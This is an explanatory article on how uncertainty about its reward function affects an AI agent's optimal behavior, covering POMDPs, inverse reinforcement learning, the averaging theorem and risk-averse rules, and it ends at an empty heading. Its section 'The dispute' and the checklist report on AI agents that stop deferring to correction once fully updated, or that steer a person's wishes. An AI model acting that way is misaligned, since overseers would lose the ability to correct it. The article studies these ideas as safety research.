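# When Uncertainty About the Objective Changes an Agent's Optimal Behavior

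## What it means for an agent to be uncertain about its objective

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a program or a thermostat. Its objective is what its designers want it to achieve. Researchers usually write the objective as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state of the world or action. An agent is uncertain about its objective when it has to act without knowing which of several candidate reward functions is correct.

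Suppose Alice asks her household robot to go to the purple door, and a vase stands on the direct route. The robot can take that route and break the vase, or go around it and arrive later. Alice did not mention the vase. She may want the robot to arrive quickly even if the vase breaks, or she may want the vase intact and have forgotten to say so. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) uses this example to test whether a robot can infer preferences that nobody stated.

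Uncertainty about its objective does not by itself make a robot act carefully or ask questions. If the robot thinks Alice probably does not mind the vase breaking, and has no way to find out, it may well walk straight through it, just as a robot with no doubts might. Whether the uncertainty changes the robot's behavior depends on the rest of the situation, which we need some standard formal tools to describe.

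### Decisions over time

The usual model of an agent that acts in a series of steps is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by four parts: states, actions, a transition function and a reward function. A state is everything about the world that affects what happens next, which in this room is where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the agent can do, such as take a step north. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In this room, a step into the vase breaks it with probability 1. The reward function R might give 10 for reaching the purple door. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

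A policy specifies what the agent does after each history of observations, for example "go around the vase, then to the door". The agent compares policies by their discounted return, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this sum equals the expected total reward if the run stops at each step with probability 1 − γ. An optimal policy has the highest expected discounted return.

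Let γ be 0.9. On the direct route, the agent breaks the vase at step 1 and reaches the door at step 2. If it goes around the vase, it reaches the door at step 4. The run ends at the door. Both candidates, R_speed and R_care, give 10 for reaching the door. R_speed counts nothing else, while R_care subtracts 5 for breaking the vase.

| Correct reward function | Return of the direct route | Return of the way around |
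|---|---|---|
| R_speed | 0.9² × 10 = 8.10 | 0.9⁴ × 10 ≈ 6.56 |
| R_care | 8.10 − 0.9 × 5 = 3.60 | ≈ 6.56 |

A robot sure of R_speed goes through the vase, and a robot sure of R_care goes around it. The uncertain robot has only probabilities over the two. Its prior is the set of probabilities it holds before an observation, say one half each. Its posterior is the set it holds afterwards, and Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

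P(R | o) = P(o | R) × P(R) / P(o)

In words, each candidate gains probability in proportion to how strongly it predicted the observation o.

Suppose the robot watches Alice cross the same room, and she takes the way around. To apply Bayes' rule, the robot needs to know how likely she was to do so under each candidate. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) provides a widely used model, in which a person picks an action with probability proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the best return available after that action and α measures how reliably the person chooses well. With α = 1 and the returns above, Alice takes the way around with probability 0.18 if R_speed is correct and 0.95 if R_care is. Seeing her do so raises the robot's probability for R_care from 0.50 to 0.84. With α = 0, Alice chooses her route at random, so she takes the way around with probability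 one half under either candidate, and the robot learns nothing from watching her.

An observation is informative about the objective only if its probability depends on which reward function is correct. Shah and colleagues use a less obvious observation of this kind, the state of the room the robot finds itself in. In one example, Alice has been walking around a room and a vase there is still whole, which would be surprising if she did not care about it. In another, the vase is far from any sensible path of hers but directly on the robot's. It would have survived whatever she cared about, so its survival carries almost no information. The robot knows where she started, and it walks through the vase.

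An agent can learn about its objective without taking its remaining uncertainty into account when it acts. Shah and colleagues' algorithm picks the single reward function that best fits the evidence, because sampling from the whole posterior proved noisy and slow. Their robot therefore learns what Alice probably wants and then plans as if it were certain. Ramachandran and Amir keep the whole distribution because behavior usually contains too little information to identify a single reward function. In their four-state example, at least three reasonable reward functions explain the same policy.

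### The reward function as a hidden part of the state

An MDP assumes that the agent can see the state. When it cannot, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has the same four parts and two more: a set of possible observations, and an observation function O(s′, a, o) that gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent keeps a belief state b, a probability for every state, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

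b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells, where the third is the goal and the other three look alike. A robot starts out equally likely to be in any of the three cells that look alike. It tries to step east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west, and it does not see the goal. Its probabilities for the four cells, from west to east, are now 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second step east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. These probabilities are the robot's belief state, and once an agent has its belief state, no further detail about earlier actions and observations would raise its expected reward.

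Under this definition, the hidden part of the state can include the reward function as well as physical facts such as position. Each label θ in a set Θ picks out one candidate reward function, which gives reward R(s, a; θ). An MDP with an unknown reward function becomes a POMDP as follows.

1. The new state is the pair (s, θ). If the room has 20 visible states and there are two candidates, the POMDP has 40 states.
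2. The visible part s changes as before, and θ never changes.
3. The reward of the pair (s, θ) under action a is R(s, a; θ). This is a single, fully specified function, so the agent no longer has any doubt about the function, only about which pair it is in.
4. The agent observes s, and perhaps what Alice does or says, but never θ itself.

The agent's initial belief over θ is the prior. When the agent can observe the state s, the update reduces to b′(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, θ) × b(θ), where o is the agent's latest observation. If o is equally likely under every candidate θ, the belief does not change.

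*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this encoding for what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. The paper proves that the game reduces to a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. It defines the robot's policy as a function of past states and actions, but not past rewards. This omission is essential because a robot that observed its reward could break one vase and learn whether the penalty was 0 or 5. A designer who gives an agent its true reward as it acts has therefore given it an observation of θ.

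The label θ can stand for almost anything. *AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the example of a coding assistant, where θ is the set of tests that the finished program should pass. Most earlier experiments used around ten candidate values of θ or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* uses about 10⁴⁰⁰.

The encoding assumes that the agent plans with a reward function, which not every trained system does. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) treat reward functions as goals but warn that doing so can mislead. In much of reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computation came before it during training, and the trained system need not represent the reward. Such a system may have no probabilities over objectives.

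### Random rewards, an uncertain world and an uncertain objective

Suppose Alice's mood determines whether she minds a broken vase, so each time a robot breaks one, the reward is −5 or 0 with equal probability. The reward is random, but the robot is not uncertain about its objective. Kaelbling and colleagues define R(s, a) as the expected immediate reward, so the robot plans with the average, −2.5. Now suppose instead that Alice either always minds or never does, and the robot gives each possibility a probability of one half. The expected reward for a breakage is again −2.5, but the robot is now uncertain about its objective.

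If the robot breaks a hundred vases and we ignore discounting, the total penalty will be about 250, give or take 25, when Alice's moods are random, but either 0 or 500 when her preference is fixed but unknown. The robot can learn from her reaction to the first vase how she will react to the other ninety-nine, but only if her preference is fixed. A robot that never sees a reaction can ignore the distinction, because any given plan has the same expected penalty in both cases.

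Uncertainty about how the world works is a separate case. The robot may not know whether the vase is glass or plastic, or whether a light brush would topple it. It can investigate without consulting anyone, by tapping the vase or watching other vases fall. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) distinguishes this from uncertainty about the goal on the grounds that an agent with unlimited data can learn its environment but cannot learn the goal without a further assumption about how goals relate to behavior. A robot could watch a thousand vases shatter and still not know whether Alice minds.

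The exponential model of Alice's choices is one such assumption, and everything the robot concludes about her preferences depends on it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by a former contributor to this research, explains that without such an assumption, we cannot tell from conduct alone whether it reflects the skilled pursuit of a preference, a bias that has nothing to do with preferences, or a mixture of the two.

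Real problems mix these kinds of uncertainty. A program that recommends medical treatments may face a side effect that occurs in one patient in ten, a diagnosis it is unsure of, and uncertainty about how much comfort the patient would give up to live longer. A POMDP can represent all three, and it treats a hidden preference mathematically the same way as a hidden disease. Uncertainty about the objective therefore does not by itself introduce a new kind of reasoning. If the agent behaves in a new way, the cause is what it can observe, what it can do, and how the designer has linked the two to θ.

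### The dispute

In the 1980s, AI researchers stopped assuming that a machine knows the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they mostly kept assuming that it knows its objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell considers this a mistake with serious consequences, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. He proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from human behavior. On this view, the uncertainty makes a machine more controllable and more willing to defer to people. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known argument for this, using a model in which an uncertain robot has reason to let a human switch it off.

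Some critics argue that the uncertainty changes little. In *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a participant who works with the idea concedes that it matters only while the agent still has something to learn. Others argue that the effect does not last. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised the problem of fully updated deference, in which an agent that has learned all it can about its objective has no further reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) introduces the debate to a general audience.

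According to the retrospective, the default practice by 2022 was to train one model of human preferences and optimize a neural network against it, without explicitly accounting for uncertainty. Theoretical work on uncertain objectives continues. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, assumes that the human knows the objective and the robot does not.

A series of checks determines whether uncertainty about the objective matters for a particular design. They are ordered this way because an early answer can make some of the later checks unnecessary.

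1. Replace the candidates with their average, R̄: weight each by its probability and add them up. An agent that maximizes expected reward and can learn nothing more about θ behaves as if it were certain of R̄.
2. Look at the decision rule. An agent that guards against the worst candidate, for instance, does not maximize the average, and may go around the vase however unlikely it is that Alice cares.
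3. Find out whether informative feedback will arrive, and whether it could still change the choice.
4. See whether an action closes off later options. A broken vase stays broken, whatever the robot learns next.
5. Ask whether a human can step in and stop the agent, and how well that human chooses.
6. Consider how long the two act together. Over many steps Alice can teach, and the robot can act so as to draw out her preferences.
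7. Check whether the agent can influence what it will learn, for example by steering Alice towards wishes that are easier to satisfy.
8. Estimate how much uncertainty remains once the agent has learned what it can.
9. Work out whether an agent that expects to learn still accepts correction in the meantime.

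## Replacing the uncertain reward function with its average

In the room with the vase, a robot that gives R_speed and R_care a probability of one half each expects a return of (8.10 + 3.60) / 2 = 5.85 from the direct route and 6.56 from the way around, so it goes around. A second robot is certain that the penalty for breaking the vase is 2.5. It values the direct route at 8.10 − 0.9 × 2.5 = 5.85 and also goes around. The two robots assign the same value to every route, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them move. The same holds for other probabilities. A robot that gives R_care a probability of 0.3 behaves like one that is certain of a penalty of 1.5, and both take the direct route because 6.75 is more than 6.56.

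### The theorem and its proof

Let P(θ) be the probability that the agent gives to candidate θ. The average reward function is

R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ P(θ) × R(s, a; θ)

A trajectory τ records every state, action and observation in one run, including anything Alice says or does. The theorem's only condition is that, under any policy π, each trajectory has the same probability whichever reward function is correct, so that P(τ | π, θ) = P(τ | π). Every policy then has the same expected return for the uncertain agent as for an agent certain of R̄, so the two agents have the same optimal policies.

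The proof starts from the definition of expected return and rearranges it.

1. Take each reward function with its probability, take each trajectory with its probability, and add up the discounted rewards: V(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | π, θ) Σ_t γᵗ R(s_t, a_t; θ).
2. The condition allows us to drop θ from the probability of the trajectory: V(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | π) Σ_t γᵗ R(s_t, a_t; θ).
3. Apart from P(θ), only the reward still depends on θ, so the sum over θ can move inward: V(π) = Σ_τ P(τ | π) Σ_t γᵗ Σ_θ P(θ) R(s_t, a_t; θ).
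4. The innermost sum is R̄ by definition: V(π) = Σ_τ P(τ | π) Σ_t γᵗ R̄(s_t, a_t). This is the value of π for an agent certain of R̄.

Moving the sum is valid when there are finitely many candidate reward functions, the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the result to infinitely many candidates and continuous states using Fubini's theorem, which gives conditions for swapping the order of two integrals.

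Suppose Alice frowns when the robot heads for the vase, but only if R_care is correct. Trajectories that contain a frown are then more probable under R_care than under R_speed, so the condition fails and θ has to stay in the formula. Past learning doesn't violate the condition. The robot that watched Alice take the way around raised its probability for R_care to 0.84, but if it expects to learn nothing more, it behaves from then on like a robot certain of a penalty of 4.2.

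Ramachandran and Amir proved the result for apprenticeship learning, in which a machine watches an expert and then has to act on its own. Their proof treats a reward function R as a list of numbers, one for each state. For a fixed policy π, the value of starting in state s is w(s, π) · R, where w(s, π) lists the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. For example, the direct route through Alice's room has a weight of 0.9 on breaking the vase and 0.81 on reaching the door, regardless of Alice's preferences. Since w does not depend on R, the expectation of w · R is w · E[R], so the best policy for the uncertain agent is the best policy for the mean reward.

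Their theorem is slightly stronger than this proof supports. It covers the policy's loss relative to the best policy for the true reward function, calculated from every possible starting state and combined into one number by any p-norm. The proof works if the losses are added up (p = 1), but it can fail if only the largest counts (p = ∞). Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions and two rooms to start in. In the first room, action a loses 0 under the first reward function and 1.1 under the second, while action b loses 1 and 0, so R̄ favors b. In the second room, the action that R̄ favors loses 0 under the first function and 2 under the second. The larger of the two rooms' losses is then 1 or 2 with b, which averages 1.5, and 0 or 2 with a, which averages 1, so a is better. An agent that knows where it starts has only one loss to consider, so the averaging theorem itself still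 holds.

The idea predates this proof, and Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) already called it well known in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. They designed a program to advise pregnant women on prenatal tests, which can detect Down's syndrome but carry a risk of miscarriage. The decision has more than 70 possible outcomes, and the program does not know exactly how much utility, or value, a given woman places on each. It plans as if each outcome's utility were equal to its mean.

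Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also treat the result as common knowledge in their off-switch paper. They write that an agent in a Markov decision process can ignore uncertainty about its reward function, and point out that this assumes the agent can learn nothing more about that function. Their argument depends on breaking this assumption, because the robot learns about the reward function from a human's decision to press the switch. They therefore accept the averaging theorem, and make the best-known case for building uncertain machines by looking at situations it doesn't cover.

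### An action that is best under neither candidate

Suppose Alice's robot can cook fish (A), mushrooms (B) or an omelette (C) for dinner. Alice loves either fish or mushrooms and gets nothing from the other, but the robot does not know which she loves. She would find the omelette fairly good in either case.

| Action | Value under R₁ | Value under R₂ | Value under R̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
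| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With both candidates equally likely, the robot picks C, the omelette. A robot that knew which candidate was correct would never pick C, since it is second best under both R₁ and R₂. But a robot certain that Alice's values are 5, 5 and 6 would also make the omelette, so the choice alone doesn't show that a robot is hedging because of uncertainty.

Suppose the values of A were 100 and −90 instead, because the fish might be extraordinary or might make her ill. The average would still be 5 and the robot would still pick C, because R̄ does not depend on how widely an action's values vary across the candidates.

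The spread does affect how much a small change in belief can matter. If R₁ has probability p, the original dish A is worth 10p, so the robot switches from the omelette to the fish only when p exceeds 0.6. The risky version is worth 190p − 90, so the robot switches when p exceeds about 0.505. At p = 0.50 it still serves the omelette, but at p = 0.51 it serves a dish that has a 49 percent chance of making Alice ill. An agent certain of the corresponding R̄ would do the same, so this is no exception to the theorem.

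### Probabilities act as weights

The formula 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂ has two readings. In one, Alice has a single preference, which is equally likely to be R₁ or R₂. In the other, she values both equally, and there is no uncertainty about her preferences. An agent that will learn nothing more about its objective has the same optimal policy under both readings.

Many other sets of candidate reward functions have the same average. One is 1.5R₁ − 0.5R₂ and 1.5R₂ − 0.5R₁, each with probability 1/2. Under these candidates, the original fish dish is worth 15 or −5, the mushrooms −5 or 15, and the omelette 6 either way, so the averages are again 5, 5 and 6. We can learn something about R̄ from an agent's choices under these conditions, but not which candidates were averaged or whether there was more than one.

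The difference between the two readings matters once the agent can learn. A remark from Alice might move the halves to 0.9 and 0.1 if they are probabilities, but if they are weights that describe what she wants, there is nothing to correct. An agent given a weighted sum of goals is therefore not uncertain about its objective, even if the weights came from the designer's own uncertainty.

### Where caution comes from

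The individual candidates still affect the robot's decision. Suppose the robot reaches an unfamiliar room and assigns probability 0.9 to a reward function under which entering is worth 2, and 0.1 to one under which entering is worth −100. The average is 1.8 − 10 = −8.2, so the robot stays out, whereas a robot that planned only for the most probable candidate would enter.

Uncertainty made the first robot more cautious than a robot that ignores the less likely candidate, but no more cautious than a robot certain that entering carries a penalty of 8.2, which also stays out. Anyone who wants to know whether uncertainty makes a difference to a design should therefore compare the uncertain agent with one certain of R̄.

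The robot's caution also depends on the prior. If the signs are reversed, so that entering has a 90% chance of a reward of −2 and a 10% chance of a reward of +100, the average becomes +8.2. The robot now enters the unfamiliar room even though doing so is probably bad for Alice. Uncertainty alone favors neither entering nor avoiding unfamiliar states. A designer who wants an agent to avoid them has to include the expected harm in the prior or write it directly into a single reward function.

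An agent that plans for R̄ can also act differently from one that plans for the most probable candidate even when no outcome is disastrous. Suppose R₁ has probability 0.55 in the original dinner example. An agent that plans for R₁ makes the fish, which has an expected value of 5.5, while one that plans for R̄ makes the omelette, which has a value of 6. Shah and colleagues' robot, which plans for only one candidate, would make the fish. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean because the posterior typically has several peaks, and the highest peak may represent the rest of the posterior poorly.

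### What the theorem assumes

Each of the following assumptions has to hold before a designer can replace the candidates with R̄.

1. The agent maximizes expected reward. A rule that also responds to the spread of the candidates can choose differently. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, for instance, derive averaging as the limiting case of a family of rules that mark down answers on which reward models disagree.
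2. The agent's future observations carry no information about θ. If they might, the average no longer settles the choice. In a model from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the best policy balances average reward against keeping options open, according to how likely the agent is to learn the true reward function at each step.
3. The agent's choice of policy does not change P(θ). A robot that could talk Alice into liking fish would have a different average for each policy.
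4. The candidates share a common scale, so that 10 under R₁ is worth as much as 10 under R₂.

The algebra in the proof works for any numbers, even ones on different scales that should not be added together, so checking the proof will not reveal a scale problem.

### The common-scale problem

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change how it ranks policies. If R₂ represents Alice's preferences, so does 2R₂. More generally, a utility function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012), which means that we can multiply it by any positive number and add any constant without changing the preferences it represents, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change the temperature.

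This freedom doesn't affect which action is best under a single known reward function, but it can change which action is best under an average. The dinner example below multiplies R₂ by different factors while keeping both candidates equally likely.

| Factor on R₂ | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | A |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 | C |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 9 | B |

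Alice's tastes under R₂, including the order of the dishes, are the same in every row, but each of the three dishes has the highest average in one row. The omelette has the highest average only when the factor is between 2/3 and 3/2. Adding a constant to R₂ doesn't change the top dish here, because raising all three of its values by 50 raises all three averages by 25.

Because probabilities act as weights, rescaling a candidate reward function has the same effect on the agent's choice as changing its probability. Doubling R₂, for example, leads to the same choice as raising its probability from one half to two thirds. Only the product of a candidate's probability and its scale affects the choice, so a prior of one half means little until the units are fixed.

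The vase room contains the same hidden choice. Both candidates give 10 for reaching the door, but this puts them on a shared scale only if reaching the door matters equally to an Alice who cares about the vase and an Alice who does not. With the original rewards, a robot that assigns R_care a probability of 0.3 breaks the vase. If every number in R_care is doubled, the direct route is worth 7.83 on average and the way around 8.53, so the robot, with the same beliefs, spares the vase.

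Decision theorists have known about the problem for decades. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, uses the mean utility function throughout, but warns in a footnote that the expectation makes sense only under certain "calibration assumptions". He suggests that readers troubled by this can treat utility as expected monetary value or some other surrogate. In a separate paper on the problem, Boutilier (2003) shows that decisions based on an average over utility functions are sensitive to how each function is represented, and uses the basic axioms of decision theory to look for conditions under which such averages are sensible.

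The usual practical answer is to fix the utilities of two anchor outcomes. Chajewska and colleagues give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0 for every patient, then use gambles to set the utilities of the other outcomes. For example, a patient might say whether she would take a pill that cures her condition with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. Her utility for living with the condition is the value of p at which she has no preference between taking the pill and living with the condition.

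These gambles establish the spacing of outcomes within one utility function but not the size of one function relative to another, because a patient with utilities u and a patient with utilities 2u answer every gamble in the same way. The anchors set the relative size by convention, counting the distance from worst to best equally for everyone. This convention is reasonable for medical advice, but it treats a person who cares little about any of the outcomes like a person who cares a great deal.

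Setting the best and worst available options to 1 and 0 also lets irrelevant options affect the choice. If the dinner had a fourth dish, D, worth 0 under R₁ and −90 under R₂, the robot would have no good reason to cook it. But R₂ would now range from −90 to 10, and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 would bring the other dishes' values closer together.

| Action | R₁, rescaled | R₂, rescaled | Average |
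|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The robot switches from the omelette to the fish because of a dish it would not make either way. Universal anchors, such as those in the medical example, avoid this because they don't change with the menu, but someone still has to choose them.

Ramachandran and Amir's exponential model of Alice's choices offers another way to set the scale. If α, her reliability in that model, is the same for every candidate, larger rewards predict more consistent choices, so her behavior provides evidence to distinguish R₂ from 2R₂. This helps only to the extent that the assumption about α holds. A candidate with doubled rewards and half the α predicts exactly the same behavior, and people can be careless about things that matter greatly to them. The algorithm also assumes that no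 reward exceeds a fixed bound, which excludes large scales. Multiplying every candidate by the same factor is harmless, as they point out, but the dinner depends on the ratio between the candidates' factors.

The scale can come from a shared unit such as money, from anchor outcomes, or from a model of behavior. Each requires an assumption that goes beyond the preferences themselves. A designer who uses R̄ should be able to say where its scale came from. To test whether the scale matters, the designer can multiply one candidate reward function by 2, then by one half, and see whether the recommended policy changes. If it does, the result depends on the choice of scale as well as on the agent's beliefs about Alice.

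### Averaging in current methods

Several recent methods use the theorem to avoid planning with a whole distribution over reward functions. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner can find its policy by planning for the expected reward under its current posterior. The paper warns, however, that maximizing expected return may not be enough where safety is critical.

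*Supervised Reward Inference* trains a neural network to predict rewards from behavior by minimizing squared error. The mean minimizes expected squared error, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, the predicted reward function approaches the posterior average, even though the network never represents a probability distribution. In one experiment, the input behavior was a simulated robot arm reaching towards a goal without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred rewards to pick up and place an object closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for a policy trained on the true rewards.

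A system with one reward model and no visible uncertainty can thus behave as a fully uncertain agent would, if it will learn nothing further. This does not automatically extend to language models, because their developers usually fit reward models to comparisons between answers rather than to numerical rewards.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study the average itself. They consider a machine that has watched an expert in one environment and has to act in another, perhaps with limits on what it may do. The reward functions that fit the expert's behavior can have different optimal policies in the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli choose the policy with the smallest average shortfall, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for each candidate reward function, averaged over the candidates.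 The alternatives are to pick any one candidate or to prepare for the worst of them, which can be too conservative and is hard to compute.

The best achievable value under each candidate reward function does not depend on what the machine does, so minimizing the average shortfall is the same as maximizing the average value. By the averaging theorem, a policy's average value across the candidates equals its value under their average, the centroid, so the machine can plan for that single reward function. This remains true when the machine's behavior is limited, because the theorem applies to every policy.

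The set of candidates is unbounded, however, since any reward function that explains the behavior still explains it after multiplication by a thousand. The set must be bounded before an average can be taken, and choosing the bounds brings back the scale problem. Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior keeps every reward between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this seemingly neutral choice can favor some policies over others before the expert has done anything. For instance, an action that leads to more options has more ways of turning out best. They instead bound the values of states and the advantages of actions, choosing the bounds so that, in the expert's environment, every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal volume of reward functions.

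With these bounds, the centroid has a simple formula, so the machine does not need to sample reward functions. If the expert always acts optimally, then in each state the expert visited, the centroid gives 1 to the expert's action and 0 to the others. If the expert follows the exponential choice model, the centroid gives each action log(π(a | s) / max π(a′ | s)), where π(a | s) is how often the expert takes action a in state s. Suppose Alice takes the direct route 5 percent of the time and the way around otherwise. The direct route gets log(0.05 / 0.95), or about −2.9, and the way around gets 0.

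These formulas also show a weakness of averaging over everything that could explain a person's behavior. Alice may have walked around the vase to reach the purple door, but the centroid for an optimal expert rewards all her steps equally and does not single out the door. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations are consistent with this. When they reversed the arrow actions on a ten-by-ten grid, so that "left" moved the machine right, the centroid policy mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions and closely resembled a policy they had built purely to mimic the expert. The simulations do not measure how well either policy serves the expert's real goal. The new bounds ensure equal treatment of policies in the original environment, but this may not carry over to the altered one.

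## Checking the decision rule: agents that do not maximize the average

Suppose Alice's robot can cook either eel or an omelette. The eel is worth 12 under one candidate reward function and 1 under the other, each with probability one half. The omelette is worth 6 under both. The eel averages 6.5, so a robot that maximizes expected reward cooks it, and so does a robot certain that eel is worth 6.5. A robot that judges each dish by its worst possible value makes the omelette. It would have cooked the eel if it had been certain that eel was worth 6.5, so its uncertainty changes its behavior even though it will learn nothing more about Alice's tastes.

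The averaging theorem doesn't cover this robot, because the theorem relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of the candidates' returns. A minimum or a standard deviation depends on how V(π, θ), the expected return of policy π under candidate θ, varies across the candidates, and averaging the rewards into R̄ removes that variation.

### Rules that respond to spread

Researchers mostly use four rules of this kind.

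- Worst case: choose the policy with the highest min_θ V(π, θ).
- Average minus a penalty for spread: maximize E[V] − k × SD[V], where SD is the standard deviation across candidates and k sets the size of the penalty. Some versions subtract the variance instead.
- Conditional value at risk, or CVaR: maximize the average of V over the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent.
- Minimax regret: the regret of π under θ is the best return that any policy could get under θ, minus V(π, θ). Choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

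*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) computes CVaR for a list of separate candidates as max_c (c − E[max(0, c − V)] / (1 − α)), where 1 − α is the share of cases counted as the worst. The table uses k = 0.5 and α = 0.5. The eel's standard deviation is 5.5.

| Rule | Eel (E) | Omelette (C) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 6.5 | 6 | E |
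| Worst case | 1 | 6 | C |
| Average minus half the standard deviation | 3.75 | 6 | C |
| CVaR over the worst half | 1 | 6 | C |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 5 | 6 | E |

Minimax regret favors the gamble here, even though it sounds cautious. Cooking the eel loses at most 5 compared with the better dish, while making the omelette may lose 6. Under the other cautious rules, the choice depends on the settings, and the robot goes back to the eel if k is below 1/11 or if CVaR is taken over more than the worst 11/12 of cases.

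The worst-case rule has no such setting, and it ignores the probabilities. A robot using this rule goes around the vase even if it thinks there is only a one in a million chance that Alice cares.

V already averages over chance events such as Alice's moods, so these events do not make V vary more across candidates. A risk-averse robot therefore has to distinguish random moods from a fixed but unknown preference, even if it never sees her reaction.

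Some of these rules also make the problem of a common scale worse. Adding a constant to every return under one candidate never changes which option has the highest average, but it can change which has the best worst case. Suppose we add 10 to every return under the second candidate. The eel is then worth 12 under the first candidate and 11 under the second, and the omelette is worth 6 and 16. Alice's preferences under each candidate are the same as before, yet the worst-case robot now cooks the eel. A designer who uses this rule has to justify each candidate's zero point as well as its scale. Minimax regret avoids this problem because the constant cancels when we subtract one return from another under the same candidate.

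A penalty on the standard deviation has a different flaw. With k = 1.5, the eel scores −1.75, so the robot would choose to cook something worth 0 for certain, even though the eel is worth more than 0 under both candidates.

Hahami and colleagues derive a formula that doesn't do this: −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where r is the uncertain reward and a smaller β means more caution. The result approaches the average reward as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. The eel scores 6.35 at β = 100, 5.06 at β = 10 and 1.69 at β = 1. If the reward is normally distributed, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For the eel, this shortcut is accurate at β = 100 but gives −8.6 at β = 1, far below the eel's lowest possible reward.

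### Risk aversion in learning from demonstrations

Brown and colleagues developed BROIL, a method for machines that learn from demonstrations. It maximizes λ × E[V] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[V], so λ = 1 gives the averaging agent and λ = 0 a purely risk-averse one. They chose CVaR over value at risk, which is the return at the cutoff for the worst cases, because value at risk doesn't measure how bad returns get beyond that cutoff and is hard to optimize, while CVaR can be optimized with just a linear program.

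The first test had no demonstrations and no further learning. A factory machine ages through four states, and in each one the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average but has a small risk of costing a lot, and this risk grows as the machine ages. The agent drew 2,000 reward functions from its prior and computed CVaR over the worst 1 percent. It never replaced parts with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 it always replaced them in the last state and sometimes in the second and third. Intermediate values of λ lowered expected return slightly and greatly improved returns in the worst cases.

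In the second test, the agent saw one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator stayed on white, but the agent also had to act in a corner the demonstrator never visited, where the shortest way out crossed red. The averaging agent took the shortcut. A risk-averse agent that measured its return relative to the demonstrator's avoided red. A risk-averse agent that used plain return crossed one red cell, because white cells might also have negative rewards and the longer path has more of them. The two risk-averse agents differ only in whether they subtract the demonstrator's return, a constant under each candidate reward function. Subtracting it would not change the averaging agent's choice.

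These are small problems chosen to make the behavior easy to see. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions and to environments whose workings the agent doesn't know.

Bayesian REX (2020) learns a distribution over reward functions from ranked demonstrations. It compresses video frames into a short list of features, then samples hundreds of thousands of reward functions, each a weighted sum of those features. In the Atari game Beamrider, a player who does nothing can survive for tens of thousands of frames without scoring, because after a hit the game sends no enemies until the player moves. The learned reward functions rewarded long survival, so this idle policy had a high average return, but its return at the fifth percentile was deeply negative, which marked it as risky. The researchers fixed this problem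 by adding the idle run as a badly ranked demonstration and sampling again.

The Bayesian REX agents maximized either the mean or the most probable reward function, and beat two earlier methods on three of five games. The researchers used risk as a warning, and it played no part in the agents' decisions. A designer can likewise use the spread as a warning while the agent still maximizes the average.

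### What averaging an ensemble does

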